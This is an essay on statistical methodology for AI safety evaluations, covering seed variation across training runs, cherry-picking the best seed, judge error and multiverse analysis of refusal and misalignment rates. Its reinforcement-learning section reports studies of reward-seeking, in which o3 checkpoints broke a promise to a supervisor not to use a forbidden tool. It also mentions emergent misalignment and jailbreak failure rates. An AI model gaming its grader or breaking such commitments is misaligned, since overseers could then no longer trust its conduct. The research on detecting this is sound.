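A spread of 8 points is far too small to explain a fall from 90% to 13%, but it might explain one of the smaller findings. Baines and colleagues left two of the charter's seven rules out of the fine-tuning examples, and found that midtraining raised the 27-billion-weight model's compliance with those two from 26% to 37%. If single models also vary by 8 points on this measure, the difference between two of them has a standard error of about 11 points, which is as large as the effect. The largest model's rise, from 19% to 53%, is more convincing.

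### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Wang and colleagues found that reinforcement learning can also cause emergent misalignment when the grader rewards bad advice or insecure code. Another concern is *reward-seeking*, where a model does whatever it believes the grader rewards, even against its developer's wishes. This can be impossible to see during training, because an honest model and a reward-seeking one behave identically as long as the grader rewards honesty.

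To measure reward-seeking, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, fine-tuned two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and in the other the two preferences are swapped. Both copies then faced a task they could finish only by using a tool they had to promise a supervisor not to use.

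The models were unfinished versions of OpenAI's o3, saved during reinforcement learning without safety training. An early version broke its promise 40% of the time when the documents described the grader as rewarding task completion, and 24% when they described it as rewarding honesty. For a late version, the figures were 87% and 9%, so the effect of what the grader supposedly rewarded grew from 16 to 78 percentage points.

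For a second set of tests, on coding style, Højmark and colleagues took four versions of o3 and fine-tuned each 36 times, for 144 models in total. They estimated a probability of 1.000 that the grader's influence grew. But the 36 fine-tunes differ in the documents they used, and all 144 models descend from one reinforcement learning run, so the estimate applies to that run. They acknowledge this, and think the run is indicative of others.

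Two other models give them some support. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained both by reinforcement learning on coding tasks until they cheated on the tests. On one measure of style, the grader's influence was 86 points in the first model, compared with 33 in the same model without that training. In the second, it was 15 points, compared with 2. The influence was larger with the training in both cases, but its size differed greatly between the two. Because the models themselves also differ greatly, this is little evidence of how much a second o3 run would have differed from the first.

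There are theoretical reasons to expect reinforcement learning runs from one recipe to diverge. A model can only be rewarded for strategies it tries, so the strategies it happens to use early get reinforced and become more common. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* calls this a "rich-get-richer" process and examines how it depends on the model's state when reinforcement learning begins. *Physics of RL*, another simplified model, has a boundary between conditions in which reward-seeking takes over and those in which it does not. The boundary's position depends on how varied the training tasks are and how likely the model was initially to reason about reward. Two runs that start close to such a boundary might end up on opposite sides.

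A standard example from probability theory shows how much the starting point can matter. An urn holds one red and one blue ball. A ball is drawn at random and returned with another of the same colour, and this is repeated many times. In every run the share of red balls settles at some value, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0% and 100%. If the urn starts with 50 balls of each colour, most runs settle close to 50%, with a standard deviation of about 5 points. The average over many runs is 50% in both cases.

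In real reinforcement learning, unlike in the urn, some strategies earn more reward than others, and these tend to win out regardless of what happens early on. But honesty and reward-seeking can earn the same reward for much of training, in which case chance early in training could determine which one the model learns. Testing this would require several reinforcement learning runs from the same starting weights, with a separate result for each.

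## Are training seeds researcher degrees of freedom?

A training seed is a researcher degree of freedom when a developer trains several models, looks at their scores and then decides which ones count. It is not one if the developer picks the seed once and keeps the resulting model, because the seed then acts like the chance that decides who volunteers for a psychology study. Even so, retraining and multiverse analysis both replace a single result with a set of results that could have occurred.

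### The case for the analogy

Steegen and colleagues called the usual single analysis "an N = 1 sample from the multiverse", and the phrase also fits safety evaluations well. Just as Durante's team published one of 120 possible p-values for religiosity, a developer who tests one instance publishes one of many possible refusal rates, and in both cases readers cannot see the others.

Taken literally, the definition of a researcher degree of freedom also includes seeds, because a researcher chooses one number, could reasonably have chosen another, and might then have got a different result. In *We need to talk about random seeds*, Bethard (2022) argues that researchers should tune the seed like any other *hyperparameter* (a setting, such as the learning rate, that they choose before training). They would try several seeds and keep the one that does best on a validation set (data held back for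 such choices).

Bethard also sorted 85 articles on language processing by how they used seeds, and judged 48 of them risky. Half of the 48 used a single fixed seed. The other half compared methods by training each with several seeds, which Bethard considers risky because it leaves the other hyperparameters unexplored. But *Good practices for evaluation of machine learning systems* (2024) recommends almost exactly this kind of comparison. It points out that one method can beat another because of a lucky seed, and that giving both the same seed does not solve this, since a seed can affect them very differently. Half of the 48 articles are therefore counted as risky on the basis of a disputed judgement.

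The two papers disagree mostly about the estimand. Bethard wants to compare either the best models that two architectures can produce or all the models they can produce under any settings. Bethard is right that varying only the seed is too narrow for those comparisons, but not for a question about a recipe, because the recipe fixes every other setting. Bethard accepts varying the seed alone when a researcher has nothing else to vary.

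The comparison with the learning rate has a more serious weakness, which is that a learning rate that works well in one run will probably work well in the next, but a good seed may not. When Chang and colleagues repeated a pretraining run with its original seed, the new models were barely more similar to the old ones than models trained with other seeds were. Tuning the seed can find a good model without improving the training procedure.

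### Where the analogy breaks down

Researchers can use evidence to argue for one analytic choice over another. For example, Beall and Tracy defined the fertile days differently from Durante's team, and a biologist could produce evidence for either definition. Nobody can produce such evidence for seed 17 over seed 18, and Bethard concedes that there is "no intuitive explanation" of why one seed would be better than another. Most of the controversy about multiverse analysis concerns which options to include, and this controversy doesn't arise for seeds.

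Seeds are also *exchangeable*, which means that swapping their labels would not change what anyone expects of them. Before training, a developer has no reason to expect run 1 to be safer than run 5, because both are draws from the same known random process. People often use simple seeds such as 0, 1 and 2, but the random number generator scrambles these, so there is no reason to expect a pattern in the results.

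Because training seeds are exchangeable, the spread of results across them can be interpreted probabilistically. If 2 of 10 runs produce a misaligned model, then 20% estimates the chance that the next run will do so. The estimate is imprecise, with an exact 95% interval from 3% to 56%, but it improves with more runs. The share of significant results in a multiverse cannot be interpreted this way when the analysis options are not exchangeable, which is generally the case.

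Models from one recipe are not all exchangeable, because some may share pretrained weights. Five post-training runs on one pretrained model therefore sample only what post-training can do to that model, rather than everything the recipe can produce.

Statisticians handle such groupings with a *multilevel model*, which estimates the variation at each level separately. Rohrer and colleagues suggest that multiverse analysis also ultimately points toward some sort of multilevel model. The approaches may therefore eventually converge, but a developer who retrains a model has actually drawn from a population, while an analyst who wants to treat analytic options as draws has to argue that they resemble them.

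Another difference is that a multiverse reanalyzes existing data, while retraining produces a new model to measure. All 210 analyses in Durante's second study used answers from the same 502 women, so another 210 would add no information about other women. Each new training run does add information about the recipe, so the standard error of an average over runs shrinks with the square root of the number of runs. In the experiments by Chang and colleagues, the standard error for a recipe's failure rate was 3.44 percentage points with one model and 1.99 (3.44/√3) with three separately pretrained models.

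Trying another seed requires training a new model, which also limits who can check a result. Steegen and colleagues could run their multiverse because Durante had shared the data, but a critic of a commercial model cannot retrain it and usually does not have the training recipe.

Finally, the instance that a developer releases has a special status because people use it, whereas no analysis in a multiverse has one if the options are equally defensible. *Good practices for evaluation of machine learning systems* distinguishes testing a system that someone will deploy from testing a method, and asks for several seeds when testing a method. If four unreleased instances are unsafe, the released one is no less safe, although its developer has learned something worrying about the training recipe.

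### Are seeds the purest Type E decision?

A defender of the analogy could reply that seeds are the least problematic kind of choice in a multiverse. Del Giudice and Gangestad reserve the label Type E for decisions between options that researchers have good reason to treat as interchangeable, and say that such decisions "imply true arbitrariness". They also admit that two measures will rarely be exactly equally valid. In their simulated study of inflammation, they had to justify each Type E decision separately. They treated several cutoffs for extreme values as equivalent because the cutoffs left between 283 and 289 people in the sample, a difference that hardly affects statistical power. They accepted two versions of the inflammation score because, at worst, one would be slightly less valid.

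Seeds need no such justification because they are interchangeable by construction. A set of retrained models could therefore count as a multiverse that contains only Type E decisions. The analogy would then avoid the main objections to multiverse analysis, which concern options of unequal quality and mixed estimands.

The reply is correct about seeds before training, but the trained models are no longer interchangeable. All the analyses in a Type E multiverse estimate the same effect, and Del Giudice and Gangestad expect the results to differ only because of sampling variability and quirks of the data. With millions of participants, the results should be nearly the same. If a tester gave millions of prompts to two instances with refusal rates of 84% and 93%, the measured rates would still differ, because one instance does refuse more often than the other.

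The spread in a Type E multiverse is therefore a nuisance that better data would mostly remove, while the spread between instances is a property of the training recipe. A developer may want to know that second spread as much as the average.

### Seeds as participants

An older problem in psychology is a closer parallel to training seeds than the one multiverse analysis addresses. In *The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, Clark (1973) criticised how researchers analysed experiments with words. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether people read nouns faster than verbs, and times many participants on 20 of each. The usual test treated participants as a *random effect*, meaning a sample from a larger population, but treated the words as a *fixed effect*, meaning the only words of interest. A significant result would then apply to new people, but only for those 40 words.

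Suppose, with invented numbers, that nouns and verbs take equally long to read on average, but reading times for individual words have a standard deviation of 40 milliseconds. The mean reading times for random sets of 20 nouns and 20 verbs will then typically differ by 40 × √(2/20), or about 13 milliseconds. Recruiting more participants measures this difference more precisely but does not reduce it, so with enough participants it becomes statistically significant.

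Clark's remedy was to test the result twice. The first test, F₁, averages over words and compares participants. The second, F₂, averages over participants and compares words. According to *Taking advantage of between- and within-participant variability?*, this pair of tests is a common form of analysis in language research. Clark also combined the two into a single, stricter statistic:

min F′ = (F₁ × F₂) / (F₁ + F₂)

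If F₁ is 8 and F₂ is 6, both are typically significant, since the threshold is usually a little over 4. But min F′ is 48/14, or about 3.4, which is not significant. Forster and Dickinson, in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, simulated such experiments and found that a single test could give at least ten times the intended rate of false alarms in extreme cases. They also found that min F′ is very conservative when the words differ little, so it can miss real effects.

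Safety evaluations usually make the same mistake with another variable. Miller's formula treats the prompts as a random sample and the instance as fixed. That is correct for a claim about the instance, but in a comparison of recipes it can produce false alarms at rates like those Forster and Dickinson found.

Suppose two recipes have the same average failure rate of about 50%, and the failure rates of their instances have a standard deviation of 3.44 points, as Chang and colleagues estimated. A researcher trains one instance of each recipe, tests each on its own 1,000 prompts, and compares the two failure rates. The usual formula gives a standard error of 2.2 points, so any difference above 4.4 points counts as significant. The true standard deviation of the difference is √(2 × 3.44² + 2.2²), or about 5.4 points. If the spread is roughly normal, the researcher will report a significant difference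 41% of the time instead of the intended 5%. With 10,000 prompts per instance, the rate rises to 78%. The larger test is better at detecting a difference between the two instances, but that difference is no evidence that the recipes differ.

Other researchers have extended Clark's criticism beyond words. *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI* (Westfall, Nichols and Yarkoni, 2017) argued that conclusions from most brain-imaging experiments technically apply only to the exact pictures or words that the participants saw. *The generalizability crisis* (Yarkoni, 2022) made the same argument about tasks and research sites. It argued that psychologists clearly intend to generalise over these, but few include them in their statistical models as random effects, which can lead to "sweeping verbal generalizations" that the numbers do not support. "This training method makes models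 safer" is a generalisation of that kind if it rests on one instance.

Mehrer, Spoerer and colleagues (2020), in *Individual differences among deep neural network models*, applied the idea to neural networks. Neuroscientists often compare an image classifier's internal activity with brain activity, and many use a single network. Mehrer and colleagues trained ten copies of one classifier that differed only in their initial weights. All ten were between 84.4% and 85.9% accurate.

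They then showed each network 1,000 images, measured how far apart each layer's responses were for every pair of images, and compared these distances between networks. The networks agreed closely in the first layer, but by the last layer, the distances in one network accounted for only 44% of the variation in the distances in another. Networks trained on entirely separate sets of images from the same categories disagreed about as much. In a second type of network, the share of variation accounted for fell only to 71%.

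The networks differed much less in how they represented categories than in how they represented individual images. When Mehrer and colleagues compared only the average response to each category, such as birds or trucks, the shared variation in the last layer rose from 44% to 88%. Training had rewarded the networks for separating the categories but not for arranging the images within them in any particular way. A network might therefore match brain data well partly because of a lucky seed. Mehrer and colleagues concluded that researchers should treat networks "similarly to experimental participants" and draw conclusions from groups of them.

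On this view, a safety evaluation that gives one instance 10,000 prompts is like a psychology study in which one person answers 10,000 questions. Such a study can describe that person very well, but it cannot show how much people differ.

In some ways instances are better research subjects than people. Psychologists rarely get a random sample of the population they want to describe, whereas new training runs are random draws from exactly the population that the recipe defines. Instances also don't get tired, and they remember earlier questions only if the tester leaves them in context. But psychologists seldom care about any particular participant, while a developer may give one instance to a billion users. An evaluation before release is therefore more like a medical examination of one patient than a drug trial.

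The parallel with psychology also shows how a chance draw can become a researcher degree of freedom. *The Danger of Testing by Selecting Controlled Subsets* includes the choice of words for an experiment among the decisions that give researchers flexibility, along with when to stop collecting data. If a computer draws the words at random from a dictionary, they are a sample, but picking them after seeing how people respond to them is a researcher degree of freedom. The same distinction applies between training seeds drawn at random and seeds picked after seeing their results.

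### How seeds become degrees of freedom

Gelman and Loken's four procedures help to separate harmless from harmful uses of seeds. A developer who fixes the seed in advance and reports whatever results has run a single, prechosen test. The use becomes harmful if the developer instead trains five instances and reports only the best, because that means running five tests and selecting the most favorable result.

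If failure rates across runs follow a normal distribution, the lowest of five is on average 1.16 standard deviations below the recipe's average, which is an error of 4.0 points when the standard deviation is 3.44 points. The last column of the table gives the chance that one further run of the same recipe would be worse than the best run so far. This calculation assumes only that the runs are exchangeable, not that failure rates are normally distributed. After five runs, a sixth is equally likely to rank anywhere among the six, so it has a 1 in 6 chance of being the best.

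| Runs trained | Average gap between the best run and the recipe's average | Gap in points, if the spread is 3.44 | Chance that the next run is worse than the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 standard deviations | 0 | 50% |
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.9 | 67% |
| 3 | 0.85 | 2.9 | 75% |
| 5 | 1.16 | 4.0 | 83% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 5.3 | 91% |
| 20 | 1.87 | 6.4 | 95% |

A four-point gap is larger than the standard deviation of 3.5 points between the average failure rates of the 25 datasets that Chang and colleagues compared. A developer could make an average dataset look safer than about seven in eight of the others by reporting only the best of five runs. The gap would be smaller in points for a model that rarely fails, because its failure rate has less room to vary between runs.

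Best-of-five reporting is most misleading when a recipe occasionally goes badly wrong. In the invented recipe from earlier, nine instances in ten give misaligned answers 1% of the time and the tenth does so 41% of the time. The best of five runs will show a rate of 1% unless all five go wrong, which has a probability of 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000.

Reporting several runs does not help if the researcher chose them for their good results. *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning (Extended Version)* (2025) discusses "seed hacking", in which a researcher reports a few unusually good seeds to make a new method look better than it is. The paper simulates this with 500 training runs of one image classifier. It draws ten runs at random, keeps the best three, and presents them as results of a "proposed method" that does not exist.

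If results are normally distributed, the best three of ten runs are on average 1.07 standard deviations better than the recipe's average, which is nearly as far as the single best of five. The gap between the highest and lowest of the three is also about half what it would be for three randomly chosen runs. A reader shown the average of these three seeds, with its small error bar, would therefore think the result was both good and stable.

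#### Dropping failed runs

Researchers can also bias a result by removing bad runs. If they train five instances and leave out the one with the highest failure rate, the average of the other four is lower by 1.16/4, or 0.29 standard deviations. With a standard deviation of 3.44 points, that is only 1 point. But for the invented recipe above, leaving out every run that goes wrong lowers the reported average from 5% to 1%.

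Developers can reasonably exclude some runs, such as one that stops halfway because of a hardware fault or one whose loss rises so sharply that nobody would consider releasing the model. Two of the 50 training runs by van der Wal and colleagues stood out in this way. If a developer would always discard such runs, discarding them is effectively part of the training recipe, and the relevant estimand is the behaviour of the models that remain. However, the developer has to base the exclusion rule on something other than the safety score and set it before seeing that score.

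Without a rule, the selection can happen in good faith. A team whose first run scores badly may suspect a bug, find a plausible one and retrain. If the first run had scored well, the team might never have looked. This resembles the third of Gelman and Loken's procedures, in which researchers run one analysis but would have run another if the data had been different. This pattern is rarer with seeds than with analytic choices, because nobody can foresee a seed's effect without training the model.

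#### Stopping after a good run

Another version is to keep training new instances until one does well enough. Suppose each run of a recipe has a 20% chance of meeting a safety limit. A developer who trains up to five instances, stopping at the first success, has a 1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67% chance of getting one that passes. The developer could truthfully say that the tested model met the limit, but readers who took this as evidence about the recipe would be misled, because the next run would still have an 80% chance of failing.

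Selection among runs is harder for outsiders to detect than selection among analyses. Rohrer and colleagues regard it as an advantage of the multiverse that it needs no record of which analyses the researchers ran. A critic with the data can run all of them. Correcting for selection among seeds, however, depends on how many runs there were. A 46% failure rate looks the same in a report whether it came from the only run or the best of twenty, but the two cases are evidence for very different recipes.

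### Releasing the safest of five

Training five instances and releasing the safest is a legitimate use of the same procedure. For the invented recipe that goes wrong in one run out of ten, this would cut the chance of releasing a badly misaligned model from 10% to 1 in 100,000, as long as the test reliably detects the misalignment. The best-of-five result was misleading in that example because readers took it to describe the recipe, but it would accurately describe the released model.

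Bethard classes this kind of model selection as a safe use of seeds, and 12 of the 85 articles did it. In one example Bethard quotes, researchers chose the best seed on validation data and then reported its results on separate test data. The separate test data matters because the best score in any comparison is usually partly due to luck.

The smaller the test, the more of the winner's lead is luck. Suppose the real failure rates of the five instances have a standard deviation of 3.44 points around an average of 50%, and each instance gets its own random draw of 200 prompts. The prompts and answers then add noise with a standard deviation of 3.54 points, so the measured rates have a standard deviation of √(3.44² + 3.54²), or 4.93 points. On average, the instance with the best score will appear 1.16 × 4.93 = 5.7 points better than the mean. But only 3.44²/4.93², or 49%, of the variance in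 the scores is real, so the instance is on average only 2.8 points better. A fresh test would on average show a failure rate about 2.9 points higher than the first.

With 1,000 prompts per instance, the apparent lead is 4.4 points and the real lead is 3.6, so the first test overstates the lead by only 0.8 points. With a larger test, the selected model is safer and the estimate of its safety is more accurate.

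Chang and colleagues dealt with the same problem when they selected prompts. They wanted to know how well the tenth of jailbreaks that worked best on one model would work on another. Some prompts would have reached the top tenth by luck in the first model's answers, which would have exaggerated their success on that model. So they chose the prompts using half of that model's answers and measured their success with the other half. A developer who selects among instances could split the answers the same way, but this would remove only the luck in the answers. An instance can also come out best because the test happened to contain few of the jailbreaks that work on it, and only new prompts would reveal that.

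Selecting the best run also works only for the behaviour that the developer tests. In the recipe that Chang and colleagues studied most closely, the pretraining run that did best on plain harmful requests was hardly better than the others on jailbreaks. Selection brings almost no benefit when the real differences between runs are tiny, as Jordan found for the average accuracy of image classifiers.

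Choosing the best seed can weaken the privacy protection that *differential privacy* provides. This method adds random noise during training so that the finished model reveals very little about whether any particular person's data was used. The guarantee assumes that the noise is random, but a researcher who tries many seeds and keeps the most accurate model has let the data influence which noise is used. *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning (Extended Version)* therefore requires researchers to choose the seed truly at random.

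Even with a fresh test, the result describes only the chosen instance. If the developer later retrains with the same recipe and releases the first model, its failure rate will be about 4 points higher on average, given a spread of 3.44 points. Someone comparing the two releases could easily mistake this increase for the effect of a change in the data or the safety training.

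## Which choices in a safety evaluation do form a multiverse?

Evaluators make many choices in a safety evaluation, including the prompts and their wording, the temperature, the judge, the score at which an answer counts as harmful, and how to treat incoherent or half-helpful answers. Unlike the training seed, which is set by chance, these choices form a multiverse, because another competent evaluator could have chosen differently and published a different rate for the same instance. Much of this multiverse takes little compute to explore, since rescoring stored answers requires no new training.

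### How multiverse analysis entered machine learning

Bell, Kampman and colleagues (2022), in *Modeling the Machine Learning Multiverse*, brought the method over from psychology. They define a *search space*, which is the set of reasonable settings, and a function that measures the result. Some settings, such as the learning rate, can take any value in a range, so nobody can run every combination. Bell and colleagues therefore train models at selected points and fit a statistical model that predicts the result everywhere else:

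y = f(x) + ε

Here x is a combination of settings, f(x) is the expected result with those settings, and ε is noise.

Bell and colleagues' first case study was about Adam, a popular algorithm for adjusting a network's weights. Researchers disagreed about whether it produces worse image classifiers than an older algorithm, stochastic gradient descent with momentum. The study compared the two at 96 combinations of the learning rate and one other setting. The older algorithm produced better classifiers over a wide middle range of learning rates, and Adam did better outside it. The learning rate accounted for about 99% of the variation in the gap between them, so researchers who used different learning rates could easily have reached opposite conclusions.

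The search spaces in the paper include settings such as learning rate, batch size, model and dataset, but not the seed, so differences between runs with the same settings fall into the noise term ε. Bell and colleagues trained only one model at each point and assumed, for simplicity, that the noise was equally large everywhere. They suggest that estimating the noise separately at each point would help researchers decide whether the next run should repeat a setting or try a new one. Equal noise would be a poor assumption for safety evaluations if some training recipes occasionally go badly wrong and others never do.

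Learning rate, model and dataset are all part of the recipe. Varying them can test a general claim about training algorithms, but someone evaluating a finished instance can no longer change them. In *One Model Many Scores*, Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2024) studied choices made before training separately from those made after it. They used US census data to build models that predict whether people on low incomes have public health insurance. Their fairness score is the largest gap between racial groups in either the true positive rate or the false positive rate, so 0 is perfectly fair and 1 is the worst possible score.

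The first study varied nine design decisions, such as whether to include a person's race as an input, how to group ages and which algorithm to use. This gave 61,440 combinations, or "universes", whose scores covered the whole range from 0 to 1. The second study varied only the evaluation of each model, using two ways of grouping people by race, two rules for leaving out small groups and seven choices of test population. This gave 28 evaluations per model and 1,720,320 scores in all. For 94.51% of the models, the highest and lowest of the 28 scores were at least 0.9 apart. A dishonest developer could therefore make almost any of these models look fair or unfair by choosing how to evaluate it.

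That result probably overstates how much honest evaluators would disagree. A test on San Francisco alone measures something different from a test on the whole population, and Simson and colleagues strongly discourage leaving out small groups. The smallest group also makes up only about 0.01% of the data, and the error rate for so few people can easily be 0 or 1 by chance.

Simson and colleagues also repeated their first study five times with different random seeds, because the random split into training and test data can affect fairness. The spread of scores and the ranking of the most important decisions were very similar each time. They could combine choices with seeds in this way because their models were small, conventional classifiers.

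### One set of answers, several rates

Larsen's published counts are enough to calculate a small multiverse for refusals. Two judges labelled the same 35,005 answers from two models as refusal, partial help or full compliance. The table gives the share of unsafe answers for each judge and each way of treating partial help.

| Judge | Partial help counts as safe | Partial help counts as unsafe |
|---|---|---|
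| Llama 3.1 70B | 5.6% | 13.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 8.3% | 19.6% |

The highest rate is 3.5 times the lowest, although both come from the same models and answers. Whether partial help counts as safe also affects comparisons between models. By the Claude judge's labels, Gemma 3 refused 78.5% of requests and gave partial help on 14.4%, while Qwen 3 refused 92.5% and gave partial help on 6.5%. Qwen 3 is safer under either rule, but its lead is 14 points if partial help counts as unsafe and about 6 if it counts as safe.

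The rule for labeling partial help also changes how consistent a model seems. With three labels, 24.9% of prompts got mixed labels across the 20 answers in Larsen's data, averaged over four models. With two labels, this fell to 17.8% when partial help counted as compliance and 11.4% when it counted as refusal.

A judge can also add randomness. At temperature 0, one of the Qwen models gave exactly the same answer five times to each of 154 prompts. The Claude judge, which ran at temperature 1.0, labelled those identical answers inconsistently for 9 of these prompts. Which judge to use is a choice, but this inconsistency is noise, which an evaluator can reduce by averaging several labels.

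Studies of emergent misalignment usually ask the judge for a score from 0 to 100 and call an answer misaligned if it scores below 30. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, rescored one set of answers with different judges and varied whether a score exactly at the cut-off counts as misaligned. The misalignment rate ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. The boundary rule can matter if a judge often gives round numbers such as 30.

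That range is wide compared with some of the effects researchers look for. When Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model on harmless but unpopular aesthetic preferences, 5.88% of its coherent answers counted as misaligned. If two papers report 5% and 10% for different datasets, the scoring alone could explain the difference.

Domingues and colleagues cite this result as a reason for building a common benchmark. They used two judges from different companies and tested whether the ranking of models held under 15 combinations of cut-offs. Both judges ranked all eight models in the same order. They gave the model that changed most after fine-tuning scores of 0.551 and 0.579, on a scale where 1 is the worst possible change. Rankings can therefore be more stable than rates, at least when both judges use the same detailed instructions and the models differ widely.

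Their benchmark also excludes incoherent answers, a common practice. Fine-tuning lowered the share of coherent answers by 26.5 percentage points on average for one Qwen model. In a hypothetical case where 265 of 1,000 answers are incoherent and 74 of the rest are misaligned, the misalignment rate is 10.1% among coherent answers but 7.4% among all answers. Domingues and colleagues acknowledge that when coherence drops a lot, the remaining answers may be a skewed sample.

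### When the judge is wrong

The human audit by Chang and colleagues produced the largest shift in a rate. Two of the researchers labelled 400 answers to jailbreaks without seeing the judge's labels. After weighting the answers to represent the full set, they estimated that the models had failed to refuse in 29.7% of cases, while the judge's labels gave a rate of 54.9%. The judge correctly labelled 97.7% of the real failures, but only 52.8% of the answers it labelled as failures were real ones.

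A simple correction for this kind of judge is to multiply its failure rate by the share of its failure labels that are correct. Here that gives 54.9% × 0.528 = 29.0%, close to the human figure. Chang and colleagues applied the correction separately to their two sources of jailbreaks, which produced the drop in the average failure rate mentioned earlier, from 52.8% to 27.8%. The 95% interval for the corrected average is 23.0% to 32.4%.

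This 25-point shift is far larger than the spread between twelve instances of one recipe, whose average failure rates ranged from 46% to 51% by the judge's labels. Training more instances would have given a more precise estimate of that spread but would not have reduced the 25-point error.

The audit hardly changed the comparisons between models. The extra agreement between models that share pretrained weights was 0.173 before the correction and 0.168 after it. The change is small partly because the correction multiplies every model's rate by the same factors. It would not correct for a judge that is harsher on some instances than on others.

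A separate set of human labels gives weak evidence of this problem. Chang and colleagues labelled about 300 answers from each of four instances. One instance tied for the highest failure rate by the judge's labels (49.3%) but had the lowest by human labels (26.7%). With so few answers, chance could explain the reversal, but the judge's ranking of similar instances may not be reliable.

Human labels depend on choices too. In the 400-answer audit, the two researchers disagreed 28 times about whether an answer was a refusal or a harmless form of compliance, and the same researcher chose refusal in 27 of those cases. They settled these disagreements by discussion, but two other people might have counted more or fewer of the answers as refusals.

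The judge's uncorrected labels do not belong in a multiverse next to the corrected ones. Once an audit has shown that nearly half of a judge's failure labels are wrong, its raw rate is no longer a defensible alternative and should be corrected. A multiverse would not have revealed the error if every judge in it had made the same mistake. Flawed prompts can go unnoticed in the same way. Gupta and colleagues checked a deception benchmark whose reported agreement with human labels was 97.1%, and found that 18% of its scenarios lacked the facts needed to tell whether the model had deceived anyone.

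### Prompts and temperature

The choice of prompts can matter as much as the scoring. In Larsen's test, 112 of the 876 prompts asked for copyrighted text, and one Llama model fully complied with these 45.9% of the time. Its overall compliance rate was 5.9%, so most of its compliant answers were to copyright requests. An evaluator who doesn't regard copying a song lyric as a safety failure would get a much lower rate.

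The choice of prompt set can also change which training data appear harmful. Domingues and colleagues compared their 3,202 test items with the eight open questions that Betley and colleagues introduced. On those eight questions, eight models fine-tuned on insecure code had an average misalignment rate that rounded to 0.00. On the larger benchmark, the same models had become noticeably more prone to discrimination. Across the two tests, 21% of pairs of fine-tuning datasets ranked in opposite orders.

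Fraser and colleagues found that benchmark papers have used temperatures of 0.01, 0.7 and 1.0, and that the effect of temperature differs between models. Their Llama models were on average more harmful at 0.7 than at 0, but their Mistral models showed no clear difference. In Larsen's test, full compliance was lowest at 1.0, possibly because the answers became less coherent and so less useful. No fixed adjustment can therefore convert a rate at one temperature into a rate at another.

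The "trivial" changes that Fraser and colleagues warn about are of different kinds. They tested 150 saved models, varying the seed, the number of passes through the fine-tuning data and the temperature, among other things. The seed introduces chance variation, the number of passes is part of the training recipe, and the temperature is an evaluation choice. All three changed the harmfulness score in at least some cases, but they call for different responses.

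### Sorting the choices

Del Giudice and Gangestad's distinction between equivalent, non-equivalent and uncertain options also works for safety evaluations. The table applies it to the main choices.

| Choice | Typical options | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Wording of a prompt | Paraphrases with the same meaning | Equivalent: combine them |
| Judge | Several models | Equivalent if they match human labels about equally well; otherwise correct or drop the worse one |
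| Cut-off for "misaligned" | A score below 20, 30 or 40 | Uncertain: show the results side by side |
| Partial help | Safe or unsafe | Different estimands: report both rates |
| Incoherent answers | Left out or kept in | Different estimands: say which one the claim is about |
| Temperature | 0, 0.7 or 1.0 | Use the setting that users get; if it is unknown, show several |
| Kinds of harm | With or without copyright, for example | Different estimands: report each kind separately |

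Some of these classifications depend on the claim being tested. A test of whether a model refuses requests and a test of whether its answers do harm can give different results. Fraser and colleagues found that one fine-tuned Llama model fulfilled more unsafe requests the longer it trained, while the average toxicity of its answers to hate-speech requests changed much less. A developer who claims that a model refuses unsafe requests should measure how many it fulfills, and one who claims that its answers are harmless needs something like the toxicity measure.

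### Combining choices with instances

The following design is invented. A laboratory trains five instances of one recipe and wants to know how often their coherent answers are misaligned at temperature 1.0, the setting its users get. It has 1,000 prompts and four choices with more than one defensible option:

- two wordings of every prompt;
- two judges that match human labels about equally well;
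- three cut-offs, so that a score below 20, 30 or 40 counts as misaligned;
- two coherence cut-offs, which leave out answers with a coherence score below 30 or below 50.

These give 2 × 2 × 3 × 2 = 24 combinations, or 120 rates across the five instances. Only the wording requires new answers, so the laboratory collects ten sets of 1,000 answers, has both judges score each set, and calculates the rest. Once the five instances exist, evaluating all 24 combinations adds little work.

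In this example, the wording and the coherence cut-off change the misalignment rate by less than a point. The table therefore averages over them and shows how the rate depends on the judge, the other cut-off and the instance.

| Judge and cut-off | Instance 1 | Instance 2 | Instance 3 | Instance 4 | Instance 5 | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, below 20 | 4% | 3% | 6% | 2% | 5% | 4% | 1.6 points |
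| A, below 30 | 6% | 5% | 8% | 4% | 7% | 6% | 1.6 points |
| A, below 40 | 9% | 8% | 11% | 7% | 10% | 9% | 1.6 points |
| B, below 20 | 7% | 6% | 9% | 8% | 5% | 7% | 1.6 points |
| B, below 30 | 9% | 8% | 11% | 10% | 7% | 9% | 1.6 points |
| B, below 40 | 12% | 11% | 14% | 13% | 10% | 12% | 1.6 points |

The variation within each row is due to chance, because the choices stay fixed and only the instance changes. With judge A and a cut-off of 30, the rates run from 4% to 8%. Because the instances are random draws, the laboratory can estimate the recipe's average rate under that scoring rule as 6%, with a standard error of 1.6/√5, or 0.7 points. Sampling noise explains little of the spread, since with 2,000 answers per instance it would produce a standard deviation of only about 0.5 points.

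The instance is the same throughout each column, so the rates within a column differ because of the choice of judge and cut-off. For instance 1, they range from 4% to 12%. Nobody drew these judges and cut-offs at random, so the range doesn't show how likely any rate is. Adding a cut-off of 50 would raise the column's average without changing the model.

Pooling all 120 rates would mix the two kinds of variation. Their average is 7.8%, and the usual formula for independent measurements would give a 95% interval of about ±0.5 points. That interval is far too narrow because the laboratory trained only five instances, and it doesn't show that the answer depends on the scoring rule.

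Suppose the laboratory will release a model only if its rate is below 10%. With judge A and a cut-off of 30, all five instances pass. With judge A and a cut-off of 40, three of the five pass, which gives a rough estimate of 60% for the chance that another training run would pass under that rule. With judge B and a cut-off of 40, none pass. All five instances pass in three of the six rows, but this does not mean that the recipe has a 50% chance of being safe. The laboratory should choose its main rule before seeing the results and publish the other rows alongside it.

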